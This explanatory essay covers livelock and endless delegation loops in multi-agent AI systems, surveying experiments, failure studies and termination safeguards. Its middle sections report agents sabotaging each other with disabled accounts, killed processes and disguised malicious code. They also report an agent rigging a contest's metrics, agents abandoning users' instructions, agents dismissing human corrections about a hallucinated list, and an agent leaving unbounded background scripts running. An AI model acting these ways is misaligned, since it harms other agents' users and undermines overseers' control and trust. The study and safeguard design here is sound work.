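In another of Anthropic's experiments, published in August 2026, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that polled the system 30 times a second to try to get their own jobs accepted. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Computer networking has a close precedent. In *Eliminating Receive Livelock in an Interrupt-Driven Kernel*, Mogul and Ramakrishnan (1996) studied operating systems in which each arriving packet of data could interrupt the processor's other work. If packets arrived too fast, the processor spent all its time handling interruptions and delivered no packets. They called this receive livelock and distinguished it from deadlock because the system recovers once the load drops. This is a looser use of "livelock",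 since the lack of progress is temporary.

They recognise it by how useful output changes as the load increases. In a well-designed system, output rises to a maximum and stays roughly level, but in a system prone to receive livelock, it then falls, eventually to zero.

Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have accepted without the flood, so it isn't clear whether the polling reduced output. The ratio of requests to accepted jobs is also less informative than it looks, because most of the requests may have been repeated attempts to submit the same jobs. A single program polling 30 times a second would make 2.4 million requests in about 22 hours. Some jobs got through, so the system as a whole was not strictly in livelock, but any jobs that never got through would be cases of starvation.

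### Agents that undo each other's work

Anthropic also gave three instances of the same model incompatible tasks on a shared machine. Each had to convert the same Python program to a different programming language. None had information about the others at first. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

Agents running on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. Anthropic classified the outcomes as force (one agent locked the others out), passivity (all but one refused to continue), truce (all agreed to a resolution), or not settled.

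Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of episodes. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. But in some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, two of the more capable models, one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done before the truce.

No outcome could satisfy all three instructions, so some conflict was unavoidable. "The program eventually stays in Rust" and "the program eventually stays in Go" are both liveness properties, since either could still come true after any finite run, but no run can satisfy both. Alpern and Schneider use a pair of properties of this form in one of their proofs.

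While the agents kept replacing and killing one another's programs, they were in a livelock in the looser sense, because all were active but the program was no closer to a stable version in any language. It is unclear whether the unsettled episodes would have gone on forever.

Agents that made a truce did not necessarily complete their tasks. They often cleaned up their malicious code and asked a human to intervene. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which version performed best. In one of these, the Go and TypeScript agents conceded to the Rust agent, abandoning their users' instructions. The Rust agent had looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

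However, agents that undo each other's work aren't always in conflict. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) describes how the bots that edit Wikipedia sometimes reverse one another's changes. Geiger and Halfaker re-examined these supposed fights in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018) and found that the overwhelming majority were routine, productive work. To distinguish conflict from routine work, they had to look at what the edits were for as well as count them.

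### A search for a list that never existed

In 2025, the AI Village agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* recounts that OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person mailing list and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with the list's name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, which at two hours a day was up to eight hours of running time each.

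The agents kept looking for the list even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk. After four days, the agents recognised that there was no list.

This happened without a circular handoff. The search could not succeed, but the agents had false evidence that it could. An organiser told them that one agent had probably hallucinated the sign-ups and that all of them had then recorded the claim in memory. A history of earlier steps can help agents notice a loop, but here the shared history was wrong and kept them searching.

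Kozobarich describes what may be the same incident, but says the search lasted one day. The agents interpreted the humans' corrections as gaslighting. Their records of the search and of their discussions about the document showed only that they had looked for it.

The search was a livelock until the agents gave it up, because it could never have succeeded. The larger project still made progress, and 23 people came to the event. A program that monitored only the overall goal might have failed to detect the wasted days.

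### Coders and reviewers

A coding agent and a reviewing agent pass work back and forth by design, so a handoff cycle is normal. The revisions are useful if the code gets closer to meeting the requirements, though not every revision has to improve it. For example, a restructuring might break twenty tests before it fixes the underlying fault. In a livelock, the coder might repair one fault by reintroducing another, or the reviewer might raise a new objection to every version.

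Sometimes the approval rule makes success impossible. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) does this deliberately, to waste the computing budgets of scammers who use language models. One of its designs requires unanimous approval from three agents with incompatible standards. No proposal can satisfy all three, so the discussion ends only when it reaches an outside limit on rounds, tokens or time. A software company could create the same problem by accident if its reviewer demanded changes to a file that its coder was told not to touch.

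*Your Token Is Gone* calls this a "consensus deadlock", but it is a livelock because the agents keep working. The "compliance deadlock" in *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* is also a livelock. In that case, the other side insists on something the agent may not do, such as clicking a link, and the agent keeps politely declining. Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Ripple Effect Protocol*, describe agents that repeatedly hand a task back and forth while each waits for the other to confirm. This too is a livelock, because both agents keep acting while they wait. They give it as an illustration and don't measure how often it happens.

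The names matter because the failures need different remedies. In these cases, searching for a circle of waiting agents would find nothing, and restarting one agent would not remove the impossible condition.

Agreement doesn't necessarily end the process either. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that agents who keep revising their answers in response to one another may agree for a moment and then diverge, so the system needs a rule for when an agreement is final. For a coder and a reviewer, the rule could be that approval applies to one exact version of the code and that nobody edits it afterwards.

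### Two agents told to keep talking

Shapira and colleagues tried to make two agents, Ash and Flux, talk in a loop by telling each to respond to the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. A February 2026 version of *Agents of Chaos* reported that the conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. A later version reports that it lasted about an hour and ended when the agents themselves stopped the scheduled jobs that kept it going, so by that account the loop was not infinite.

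It also isn't a clear case of livelock, because the instructions didn't include a task that the agents could complete. Every reply did what the researchers had asked, and the agents also designed a coordination protocol that nobody had requested. The conversation may still have been a waste for the owner who paid for the tokens, especially since someone else had started it.

The researchers got the idea from an accidental incident. Ash and Flux's owner thought that agents were stuck replying to each other, panicked and shut Flux down. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages. A log of the agents' messages alone would not have been enough to diagnose a loop.

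In another attempt, the agent started processes that kept running after its turn ended. A researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and then monitor the file for staleness. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop. But it left both scripts running and offered to build a more scalable version.

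## How often loops occur in real agent systems

The loops described so far come from anecdotes, demonstrations and controlled experiments, which don't show how often agents get stuck in ordinary use. Larger studies have examined collections of agent runs, incident reports and code. The ones below count things related to handoff cycles, such as repeated steps or programs with no stopping rule, rather than the cycles themselves in running systems, so their figures can't be compared directly.

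### Fourteen kinds of failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces from seven open-source multi-agent systems. A trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and handoffs in one run. The tasks included programming, mathematics and general jobs such as using email and shopping services.

Six experts first read roughly 150 traces from five of the systems and named the problems they saw, without a list of failures to look for. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. This produced a list of 14 failure modes called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). To test the definitions, three annotators separately labelled five traces at a time, discussed their disagreements and revised the wording. After three rounds, their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0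 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

OpenAI's o1 language model then labelled the full collection. In a test against the experts' labels, it found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported matched theirs.

| Category | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
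| | Step repetition | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Conversation reset | 2.2% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Mismatch between reasoning and action | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Premature termination | 6.2% |
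| | No or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |

These shares are from the final version, published at the NeurIPS conference. Slightly different figures, based on about 200 traces, still appear in later papers such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Step repetition, the most common mode, means needlessly redoing a completed step. An agent unaware of termination conditions doesn't recognise when the interaction should end. Both can be signs of livelock, but they also cover much milder problems. Step repetition, for example, includes both a coding agent that rewrites a finished file once and a team that goes in circles until it runs out of turns.

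The table's 15.7% for step repetition must be a share of all failure labels, not of runs, because the shares add up to 100% and one run can have several failures. The share of runs can be much higher. In 400 runs with two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7B, o1 found step repetition in 327 runs, or 82%, but it made up only about 17% of the labels because those runs had so many other failures. These 327 runs alone are a fifth of the whole collection, so by o1's count at least 20% of all runs had some repetition.

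The same 400 runs allow a comparison between two systems that simulate a software company, ChatDev and MetaGPT. Each cell gives the number of runs out of 100 with the failure:

| Failure mode | Qwen, ChatDev | Qwen, MetaGPT | CodeLlama, ChatDev | CodeLlama, MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 96 | 35 | 97 | 99 |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
| Premature termination | 1 | 47 | 25 | 26 |

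With Qwen, the choice of system made a very large difference, which may be due to how each system ends a piece of work. In ChatDev, two agents discuss each subtask until one declares it complete, whereas MetaGPT passes work from one agent to the next, as on an assembly line. Far fewer agents failed to recognize when to stop in MetaGPT, but it stopped too early in 47 runs. With CodeLlama, a much weaker model, both systems repeated steps in nearly every run.

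The other models in the collection were mostly GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models replaced all of these models long ago, so the figures are a poor guide to how often agents repeat themselves now.

### Repetition in runs that succeed

Counting repeated steps is a useful measure of getting stuck only if stuck runs have more of them. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) applied the MAST labels to agents diagnosing outages in cloud software and found high rates of step repetition in both successful and failed runs. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 71% and 59%. The paper's wording suggests that the higher rate is for successful runs, though this isn't entirely clear. Either way, the gap is small compared with the one for incorrect verification, which occurred in 66% of the model's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones.

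Jha and colleagues suggest that some repetition may be a natural part of exploring a problem. However, about 12% of the tool calls made by another model, GPT-OSS-120B, duplicated earlier ones. The researchers found no case where this was productive, although an agent could have a good reason to fetch the same data twice, such as a new theory about the outage. In the vast majority of repeats, the agent retried a failed call without fixing it. Much of the repetition was therefore probably waste, even in runs that succeeded.

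Each run in this study had a single agent, so the study offers no evidence about handoffs. It lists a share for each of the 14 modes and attributes these shares to its own runs, but every share is the same as in Cemri and colleagues, so the study isn't a second measurement of how common the modes are.

Cemri and colleagues made a similar comparison for ChatDev and MetaGPT, without telling o1 which runs had succeeded. Their percentages are consistent with 30 runs per system. If that was the sample size, repetition occurred in 4 of 22 successful runs (18%) and 8 of 38 failed ones (21%).

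Agents that were unaware of termination conditions appeared only in failed runs, and Cemri and colleagues conclude that this problem is highly likely to derail a task. But there seem to have been only four such runs. Four runs picked at random from the 60 would all be failures about 15% of the time, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, show why successful runs are worth examining. They studied agents that debate a question over several rounds, and had a language model label 500 successful debates without access to the outcome. It found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, but agents in the failed debates recovered from their errors less often. Researchers who looked only at failures would have found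 many reasoning errors and might have blamed them for the outcome. Pitre and colleagues don't count handoff loops, but looking only at failed runs could also lead researchers to blame repetition, even if it is just as common in successful ones.

Some loops help. Cemri and colleagues changed ChatDev so that work could go back for revision until the agent playing the chief technology officer approved it, up to a maximum number of rounds. The original version completed 8 of 32 programming tasks, and the version with the loop completed 13.

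### Searching code for loops without a limit

Another way to look for possible loops is to analyse agents' code without running it. In July 2026, researchers did this for 6,549 repositories, looking for places where a program could keep calling models, using tools or handing off work with no effective limit.

Searching for ordinary programming loops would miss many of these. The shop's code might contain only two short declarations that let billing and policy hand requests to each other. Neither is a loop, and the loop arises only when the harness runs the agents. The researchers' tool therefore works in three steps:

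1. It translates each project into a common description of its agents and what they can do, so that one method of analysis works for projects built on different frameworks.
2. It builds a graph of which operations can lead to which others. The graph includes loops that the programmer wrote and loops that come from the framework's own rules. A feedback path is a route through the graph that leads back to where it started.
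3. For each feedback path, it checks whether the program could keep reaching an operation that costs money or adds to the agents' stored data, and whether anything effectively limits the repetition.

In the shop, the second step would detect the loop from billing to policy and back. The third step would detect that each pass through this loop involves paid model calls, and would check for a limit such as a maximum number of turns.

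The tool reported 74 problems. The researchers reviewed them by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects, for a precision of 91.9%.

The 47 confirmed projects are 0.7% of those searched, which is a minimum for the share that have the flaw. The tool's precision covers only the problems it reported, and the researchers didn't measure how many it missed. If it found half of the affected projects, the true number would be 94, and if it found a tenth, the number would be 470, or about 7%.

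They also don't show how often loops happen when the agents run. A project may have an unlimited path that its agents hardly ever follow. And the shop's agents could pass every refund request back and forth until a limit of 20 handoffs stopped them, but the shop still wouldn't count as affected, because its loop has a limit.

### Incidents on one production platform

*Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) analyses 147 incidents recorded on a working platform where agents write, test and repair software. The platform's team numbered and logged the incidents as it diagnosed them, and 81 runs could be identified in the log. In most cases the team confirmed its diagnosis by undoing the fix and checking that the failure came back.

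Shaikh and colleagues found that agents mostly fail by ceasing to converge, meaning that each action succeeds but no longer changes the outcome. In the clearest example, an agent assigned to verify other agents' work made the same tool call 54 times in eleven minutes. Every call succeeded, so a monitor that counted errors would have recorded none. The loop ended when a person killed the run.

Another run looped six times in about an hour over a single test result. The test tried to use a service without the required login details, and the service correctly refused, but the platform treated the refusal as a fault to repair. No repair could have satisfied the test, so this was the same kind of livelock that a reviewer with an impossible approval rule causes. The study describes twelve incidents in which the platform's checks blocked correct work. In one, an agent used 107 turns without getting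 any change accepted, because the platform had misdiagnosed the fault and blocked the agent from reading the file that contained it.

These are valuable case studies, but they don't give a rate. Shaikh and colleagues call failure to converge the dominant failure, yet they deliberately don't break down the 147 incidents by type, because the log has no field for it and they thought that sorting the incidents afterwards would measure their own labelling more than the system. They also acknowledge that the log favours failures interesting enough to write down. A dull loop that ended by itself might never have been logged. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalogue of 63 incidents from deployed agents, which has the same problem. The catalogue includes runaway loops and unlimited retries, but a list of incidents can't show how many runs went well.

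Counts of automatic alarms aren't reliable either. The platform has a detector meant to stop agents that are making no progress. In one run of nearly five hours, it flagged a stall 23 times, yet the run finished with all 21 required checks passing. At one time, the detector also measured progress on some repairs by the name of the failing check, which stayed the same even as the agent fixed underlying faults, so every such repair was bound to be flagged as stalled in the third round. In one case, the agent had only a missing dictionary key left to fix before its tests would pass.

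### Teams that don't share a workspace

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act for different principals, such as a buyer and a seller. Each agent ran in its own isolated container with private documents and tools, and could reach the others only by sending messages. The study includes more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios. Its models, which include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, are much newer than those in the MAST collection.

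Shekkizhar and colleagues have their own list of 20 failure modes, and none corresponds to step repetition. They explain that step repetition presupposes a shared process. In a system like ChatDev, the agents work through one common series of steps, so anyone reading the trace can see when a completed step happens again. When each agent has its own context, there is no common series. If two agents look up the same fact, neither has repeated a step of its own, and each may be unaware of what the other has done.

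This explains why the category fits badly, but an agent with a private context can still repeat its own actions. Another category on the list, "delegation without integration", includes agents that kept asking a peer for something after a notice that it was unavailable. In one group of scenarios, whole teams got into loops of questions and never submitted an answer. Comparing only the names of the categories would give the false impression that loops had disappeared.

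The study describes which failures occur, not how often, and gives no count of delegation loops. Lead agents often contacted nobody, even when a colleague listed in the directory had a document they needed, which gave loops little chance to develop in those runs. In 46 runs led by agents using OpenAI's Codex, the lead sent no messages, so there was no delegation and no loop could form.

### What a sound estimate would need

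A sound estimate would need a random sample of all runs in a deployed system, including successful ones, and a precise definition of what to count. For handoff cycles, a program can easily search complete logs for every task that returned to an earlier holder. It is harder to judge whether the task made progress in the meantime, as when a policy agent returns a refund request with a ruling. Researchers would have to read a sample of these cycles, preferably without knowing how each run ended.

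Runs that reach a limit need a separate category, because the log can't show whether the next agent to hold the task would have finished it. Counting them all as livelocks would overstate how often livelocks occur, and leaving them out would understate it.

Using a language model to label the runs is cheaper, but its mistakes matter more when loops are rare. The test results for o1 imply that it wrongly reported a given failure in roughly 3% of the runs that didn't have it. If it had the same error rates for loops, and one run in 1,000 contained a loop, it would flag about 30 runs in every 1,000, nearly all of them wrongly. Researchers can correct for this by checking random samples of both the flagged and unflagged runs by hand. Checking the unflagged ones would also have shown how many loops the search of agent code missed.

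The sample also has to be large. If researchers found no loops in 300 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which would be 1,000 stuck requests a day for a company that handles 100,000. And runs from the same company aren't really independent. Conflicting instructions like those of the shop's billing and policy agents could cause thousands of loops in one company and none anywhere else. To estimate the rate for agent systems in general, researchers would have to sample many organisations and report the rate for each.

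## How to guarantee that delegation ends

Developers can stop requests from circulating forever without knowing how often loops occur. They have four main methods, which guarantee different things:

| Method | Rule | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Hop limit | Stop after a fixed number of holders | An end after that many holders, whatever the agents do |
| Visited list | Never return a request to an earlier holder | An end once every agent has held it, if the team is fixed |
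| Progress measure | Allow a step only if a chosen quantity falls | An end, if the quantity can't fall forever and the software measures it correctly |
| Progress breaker | Stop when the evidence of progress stops changing | An end to exact repetition, but not to activity that keeps producing something new |

All four limit the number of steps, not the running time. A deadlocked agent takes no steps, and a tool that never returns keeps its agent on the same step, so a system also needs a time limit. Even a time limit can fail. In the TypeScript version of Strands Agents, an open-source agent framework, a tool that ignores the cancellation signal can run past its deadline.

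### Hop limits

Two internet routers can also pass a packet of data back and forth, because each chooses the next router from its own table and the tables may disagree. Postel's *Internet Protocol* (1981) therefore requires every packet to carry a number no higher than 255. Each router reduces the number by at least one and destroys the packet when the number reaches zero.

Email and internet telephony have similar rules. Every mail server that handles a message adds a line to its header, and Klensin's *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (2008) describes counting these lines as an effective way to detect loops. It recommends a high threshold, normally at least 100. *SIP: Session Initiation Protocol* (Rosenberg, Schulzrinne and colleagues, 2002), the standard for setting up internet phone calls, recommends a limit of 70 hops, chosen to be high enough that a call request would never run out of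 hops on a network without loops.

These limits are generous because forwarding uses few resources. Passing a task to another agent requires at least one model call, so developers have more reason to set a low limit, even though this risks stopping a request that would have succeeded.

Suppose each holder of an ordinary refund request has a 50% chance of finishing it, so a request needs two holders on average. A limit of k holders then wrongly stops a fraction 0.5^k of these requests. Suppose also that 20 of every 1,000 requests are impossible because no agent has permission to settle them. Each of those passes through k holders before the limit stops it.

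| Maximum holders | Ordinary requests wrongly stopped | Number out of 980 | Turns spent on the 20 impossible requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 123 | 60 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 31 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1 | 200 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0 | 400 |

With a limit of five, 31 of the 51 requests that the shop stops could have succeeded. With a limit of ten, it stops 21 requests, 20 of which are impossible. Ten looks like the better choice, but this depends on how good the agents are. If each holder had only a 25% chance of finishing, a limit of ten would wrongly stop 5.6% of ordinary requests.

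Later turns also require more reading if agents pass on the whole conversation. If every turn adds one page of text, five holders read 15 pages in total and ten holders read 55.

A blog post, tianpan.co's *The Closed-Loop Escalation Bug*, recommends a cap of three to five handoffs per conversation, separate from any cap on tokens. According to the post, a looping conversation can use as many tokens as fifty good ones before a token cap stops it. In the shop, a cap of three handoffs (four holders) would wrongly stop 6.3% of ordinary requests, and a cap of five (six holders) would wrongly stop 1.6%.

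A hop limit restricts the length of each chain but not the number of chains. Internet telephony ran into this problem because a server can forward a call request to several places at once. If every copy split in two at each of 70 hops, there would be 2^70 copies, more than a billion trillion. *Addressing an Amplification Vulnerability in Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Forking Proxies* (Sparks, Lawrence and colleagues, 2008) therefore made loop checks compulsory for servers that split requests, and added a limit on the number of simultaneous branches. Similarly, if each agent may start three sub-agents, a depth limit of five still allows 363 of them. A single counter for the whole run can limit the total.

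### Default limits in agent frameworks

Most frameworks come with a limit, but they count different things. LangChain's LangGraph represents an agent system as a graph and counts super-steps, rounds in which all currently active nodes run. OpenAI's Agents SDK counts turns, and OpenAI's *Runner* defines a turn as one model call plus any resulting tool calls. Tessl's *core agents*, a third-party reference for version 0.6.0 of the SDK, gives the default limit as 10 turns. The Python version of Strands Agents has separate limits for handoffs, agent runs and time.

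| Framework | Default limit | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, Python | 10,007 super-steps | Raises an error |
| LangGraph, JavaScript | 25 super-steps | Raises an error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, Python | 10 turns (version 0.6.0) | Raises an error, unless the developer has supplied a handler |
| Strands Agents, Python | 20 handoffs, 20 agent runs, 15 minutes | Returns a result marked as failed |
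| Strands Agents, TypeScript | None | Not applicable, but it warns the developer that a run may never end |

LangChain's default limit is 400 times lower for JavaScript than for Python. The Python default used to be 25 too, according to source code quoted in a forum thread, *Best practices for parallel nodes (fanouts)*. If each handoff took one super-step and five seconds, the billing and policy agents could pass a refund back and forth for almost 14 hours before the current Python limit stopped them. OpenAI's limit of ten turns is much tighter. An agent that looks up an account and then hands off the request uses two turns, so the limit may allow only about five holders.

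Reaching a limit doesn't prove that there was a loop. LangChain's help page *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* gives an example with two nodes that lead only to each other, like billing and policy. But it warns that a complex graph may reach the limit naturally.

### Refusing to go back

The harness can list a request's holders instead of counting them, and refuse to return the request to any agent on the list. In a team of n agents, a request can then have at most n holders. The shop's policy agent couldn't hand the refund back to billing, so it would have to decide on the refund itself or send it to a person. An impossible request would take three turns instead of ten.

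This rule also blocks useful returns. If the policy agent decides that the customer qualifies, the request needs to go back to the billing agent for payment. A coding agent also needs to see its work again after a review.

The telephony standard has a more careful rule, because a call request can have a good reason to pass through the same server twice, for example if the server has translated one address into another that it also handles. Rosenberg and colleagues call this a spiral and don't treat it as an error. To distinguish a spiral from a loop, the server computes a short code from the parts of the request that affect routing and compares it with the code from the earlier visit. If the codes match, the server would route the request the same way again, so it can reject it.

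The equivalent for agents would be to refuse a returned request only if nothing had changed since the agent last held it. But a language model's decision may depend on any of the text in its context, so the codes would differ whenever an agent reworded its message, even if nobody had made progress.

Software can compare meanings instead of exact words, but it makes mistakes. tianpan.co reports a test of cycle detection on 1,575 recorded runs of a stock-market application built with LangGraph. Methods were rated by F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and penalises both missed cycles and false alarms. Checking only the pattern of calls scored 0.08, and checking only for redundant content scored 0.28. Combining the two scored 0.72 and found 86% of the cycles, which implies that about 38% of the alarms were false. Such a detector could alert a person, but probably shouldn't stop runs by itself.

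Strands Agents offers a simpler check for agents that keep handing work back and forth. In its example configuration, a run stops if fewer than three different agents held the task in the last eight turns. This would catch the loop between billing and policy but miss a loop of three agents. It would also stop a coder and a reviewer after four turns each, even if the code was improving. The check is off by default, although Strands Agents recommends turning it on.

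A visited list must also record roles, not individual copies of an agent, or it would miss the endless recursion between billing and policy.

One compromise is to allow a return if the sender can justify it. tianpan.co suggests keeping a record of handoffs outside the agents' own contexts and returning a conversation to the previous agent only if a supervisor accepts the reason. An agent that thinks it has received a request by mistake would reject it with an explanation, so the supervisor would see the disagreement between billing and policy. This seems sensible, but a supervisor that is also a language model may accept one plausible reason after another, so the system would still need a hop limit.

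### Progress measures

A progress measure is a quantity that must fall with every step and cannot fall forever. If it is a whole number that starts at k and can't go below zero, there can be at most k steps. This limit holds however the agents make their decisions, as long as the software refuses any step that doesn't lower the number.

To guarantee that delegation ends, each agent has to pass on less work than it received, and the work has to come in units that can't be divided further. Otherwise the amount can keep falling without ever reaching zero. For example, if each agent passes on half of what it receives, the amounts are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

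The number of hops remaining under a hop limit is a progress measure, but it doesn't show how much of the refund work is done. The number of blank fields on a refund form would be more informative. Suppose the form has fields for the payment date, the amount, the eligibility ruling and the final decision, and the harness allows a handoff only if the sender has filled in at least one blank field and erased none. A request can then change hands at most four times. Policy can return it to billing after making a ruling, which a visited list would forbid. If billing fills in nothing, the harness blocks the first handoff.

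However, a drop in the number of blanks must reflect real progress. An agent could write "unknown" in a field to get rid of the request, and the process would end with a useless form. The harness can prevent some of this by copying the payment date directly from the payment database, but it has no equally simple way to check an eligibility ruling.

### Naming the work an agent keeps

*LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes a rule meant to prevent endless delegation among sub-agents. Lossless Context Management, or LCM, is software that manages the memory of a coding agent called Volt. Without the rule, an agent might give its entire task to a sub-agent, which might do the same, and so on without anyone doing the work. The rule requires a sub-agent that wants to start another to describe both the work it is delegating and the work it will keep. If it can't name anything it is keeping,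 the software rejects the call and tells it to do the task itself.

Ehrlich and Blackman argue that each level must have strictly less responsibility than the one above, so delegation has to end and LCM needs no depth limit. The argument has the form of a termination proof, but the responsibility that is supposed to decrease is measured by a model's description of its own work.

Even honest descriptions of the work don't guarantee that delegation ends. In the refund recursion, the billing agent could delegate the eligibility ruling and keep the payment. The policy agent could then keep the ruling but delegate the question of when the payment cleared. A second billing agent could see that this question concerns a refund, delegate the eligibility ruling again, and keep the job of reporting the date. Each agent has described its work accurately and kept a real part of it, but the eligibility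 question can keep coming back.

An agent can also keep very little of a task. It could delegate the whole task and say that it will check the result. Checking is real work, but it doesn't make the delegated task smaller. Ehrlich and Blackman describe no way for the software to measure the kept and delegated parts, or to compare the delegated work with what the agent originally received.

The rule has exceptions too. Those for the first agent and for read-only agents that can't start others are harmless, but the rule also doesn't apply when an agent starts several sub-agents in parallel. Ehrlich and Blackman reason that parallel tasks are siblings and so don't form a nested chain. But a sibling may be able to divide its own task in the same way. If so, an agent at each level could put nearly all its work into one of two parallel tasks, and the chain could grow without limit.

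Ehrlich and Blackman saw no runaway delegation in their evaluation. This is weak evidence, because they tested Volt on questions about long collections of text, for which it relied on a tool that sends each item to a single model call that can't delegate. The rule probably prevents the most obvious failure, in which an agent forwards its own instructions unchanged, and asking an agent what it will do itself is an easy precaution. But the rule doesn't guarantee that delegation ends, so a system that uses it should also have a depth limit.

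The same software has a much better termination argument for its summarisation step. When a conversation gets too long, LCM has a model summarise part of it, but the summary is sometimes longer than the original. If a token count shows that the text hasn't got shorter, LCM prompts the model for bullet points at half the target length. If that fails too, ordinary code cuts the text to 512 tokens. As long as the original was longer than that, this last step must shorten it, whatever the model writes.

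Delegation could have a similar guarantee of ending if the software tracked a budget of credits. Suppose the first agent gets 100 credits, starting a sub-agent uses one, and any credits a sub-agent receives are deducted from its parent's balance. At most 100 sub-agents can then start, in sequence or in parallel, however they describe their work.

### Breakers that watch for progress

Shaikh and colleagues' platform now has circuit breakers that detect a lack of progress. One stops an agent after four identical tool calls, which would have ended the platform's loop of 54 identical calls 50 calls earlier. Another stops an agent after four turns in which it has neither obtained new information nor changed anything. Others limit repeats of the same failure, the effort spent on one component, and the run as a whole. A circuit breaker in ordinary web software, which stops sending requests to a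 service that returns too many errors, would not have ended the loop because all 54 calls succeeded.

New information is hard to define. Agents often reread a file after editing it to check their work, and the platform originally counted this as aimless activity. It now compares the file's contents, so rereading a file counts as progress only if the file has changed.

A breaker that uses a bad signal can do more harm than no breaker. For a time, the platform judged some repairs by the name of the failing check, so it stopped them in the third round. During that time, one run fell from completing all six components to completing three. Shaikh and colleagues fixed this by making the breaker ignore evidence that would be the same whether or not the repair was working. When they replayed old repairs, a successful one now continued past the third round, and a stuck one still stopped.

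At its first stop, the breaker can also give the repair one more round with a stronger model before ending it, but only four of the platform's eleven recovery strategies had this feature. Shaikh and colleagues have not measured how much the breakers help, and the platform was changing in other ways at the same time.

A breaker that only checks for change can't guarantee that the run ends, because an agent could write a slightly different file every round forever. It becomes a progress measure if it requires improvement on the best result so far. Suppose a program must pass 21 tests, and the harness stops the run after three rounds in a row without a new record for the number passed. There can be at most 21 new records, each taking no more than three rounds, so the run ends within 63 rounds. The coder can still break some tests temporarily while restructuring the program, as long as it sets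 a new record within three rounds.

### How an initiator knows that everything has finished

When agents hand off work, the program that started the task needs to detect when all of it is finished. Checking whether each agent is idle can fail when the agents run on different machines. For example, the program might check the billing agent while it is idle. The policy agent could then send billing a request and go idle before the program checks it. The program would treat both as finished even though billing had just started working.

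Dijkstra and Scholten (1980) solved this in *Termination Detection for Diffusing Computations*. Their algorithm requires an acknowledgement for every message and controls when each one goes out:

1. Every agent counts the messages it has sent that nobody has acknowledged yet.
2. When an idle agent with no outstanding messages receives work, the sender becomes its parent. The agent doesn't acknowledge this message yet.
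3. If more work arrives before it has acknowledged its parent, it acknowledges that work immediately, even though it still has to do it.
4. Once the agent is idle and its count is zero, it acknowledges its parent's message. It then has no parent until it receives new work.

Active agents and those still waiting for acknowledgements form a tree, with the initiator at the root. When the initiator has nothing left to do and its count of outstanding acknowledgements reaches zero, the tree is empty and no agent has work left.

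In the shop, suppose the website sends a refund request to support, which hands it to billing, which hands it to policy. Support, billing and policy each now have a parent and owe it an acknowledgement. Policy makes its ruling and hands the request back to billing. Billing already has a parent, so it acknowledges this message at once. Policy is now idle with no acknowledgements outstanding, so it acknowledges billing and drops out of the tree. Billing issues the refund and acknowledges support, and support acknowledges the website. The website now has proof that the work is over, even though the request went around a cycle.

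The algorithm adds one acknowledgement for each message, and it detects when delegation has ended but doesn't make it end. The website never gets its acknowledgement if billing and policy keep passing the refund back and forth, or if an agent crashes, so it still needs a time limit. The harness must also count everything an agent starts, because counting only messages between agents would miss the background scripts that Ash left running in the *Agents of Chaos* experiment.

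LangGraph applies the same test for completion within a single system. According to LangChain, a run ends when every node is inactive and no messages are in transit. This is simpler than Dijkstra and Scholten's problem because one program can check all the nodes.

### Who receives a stopped task

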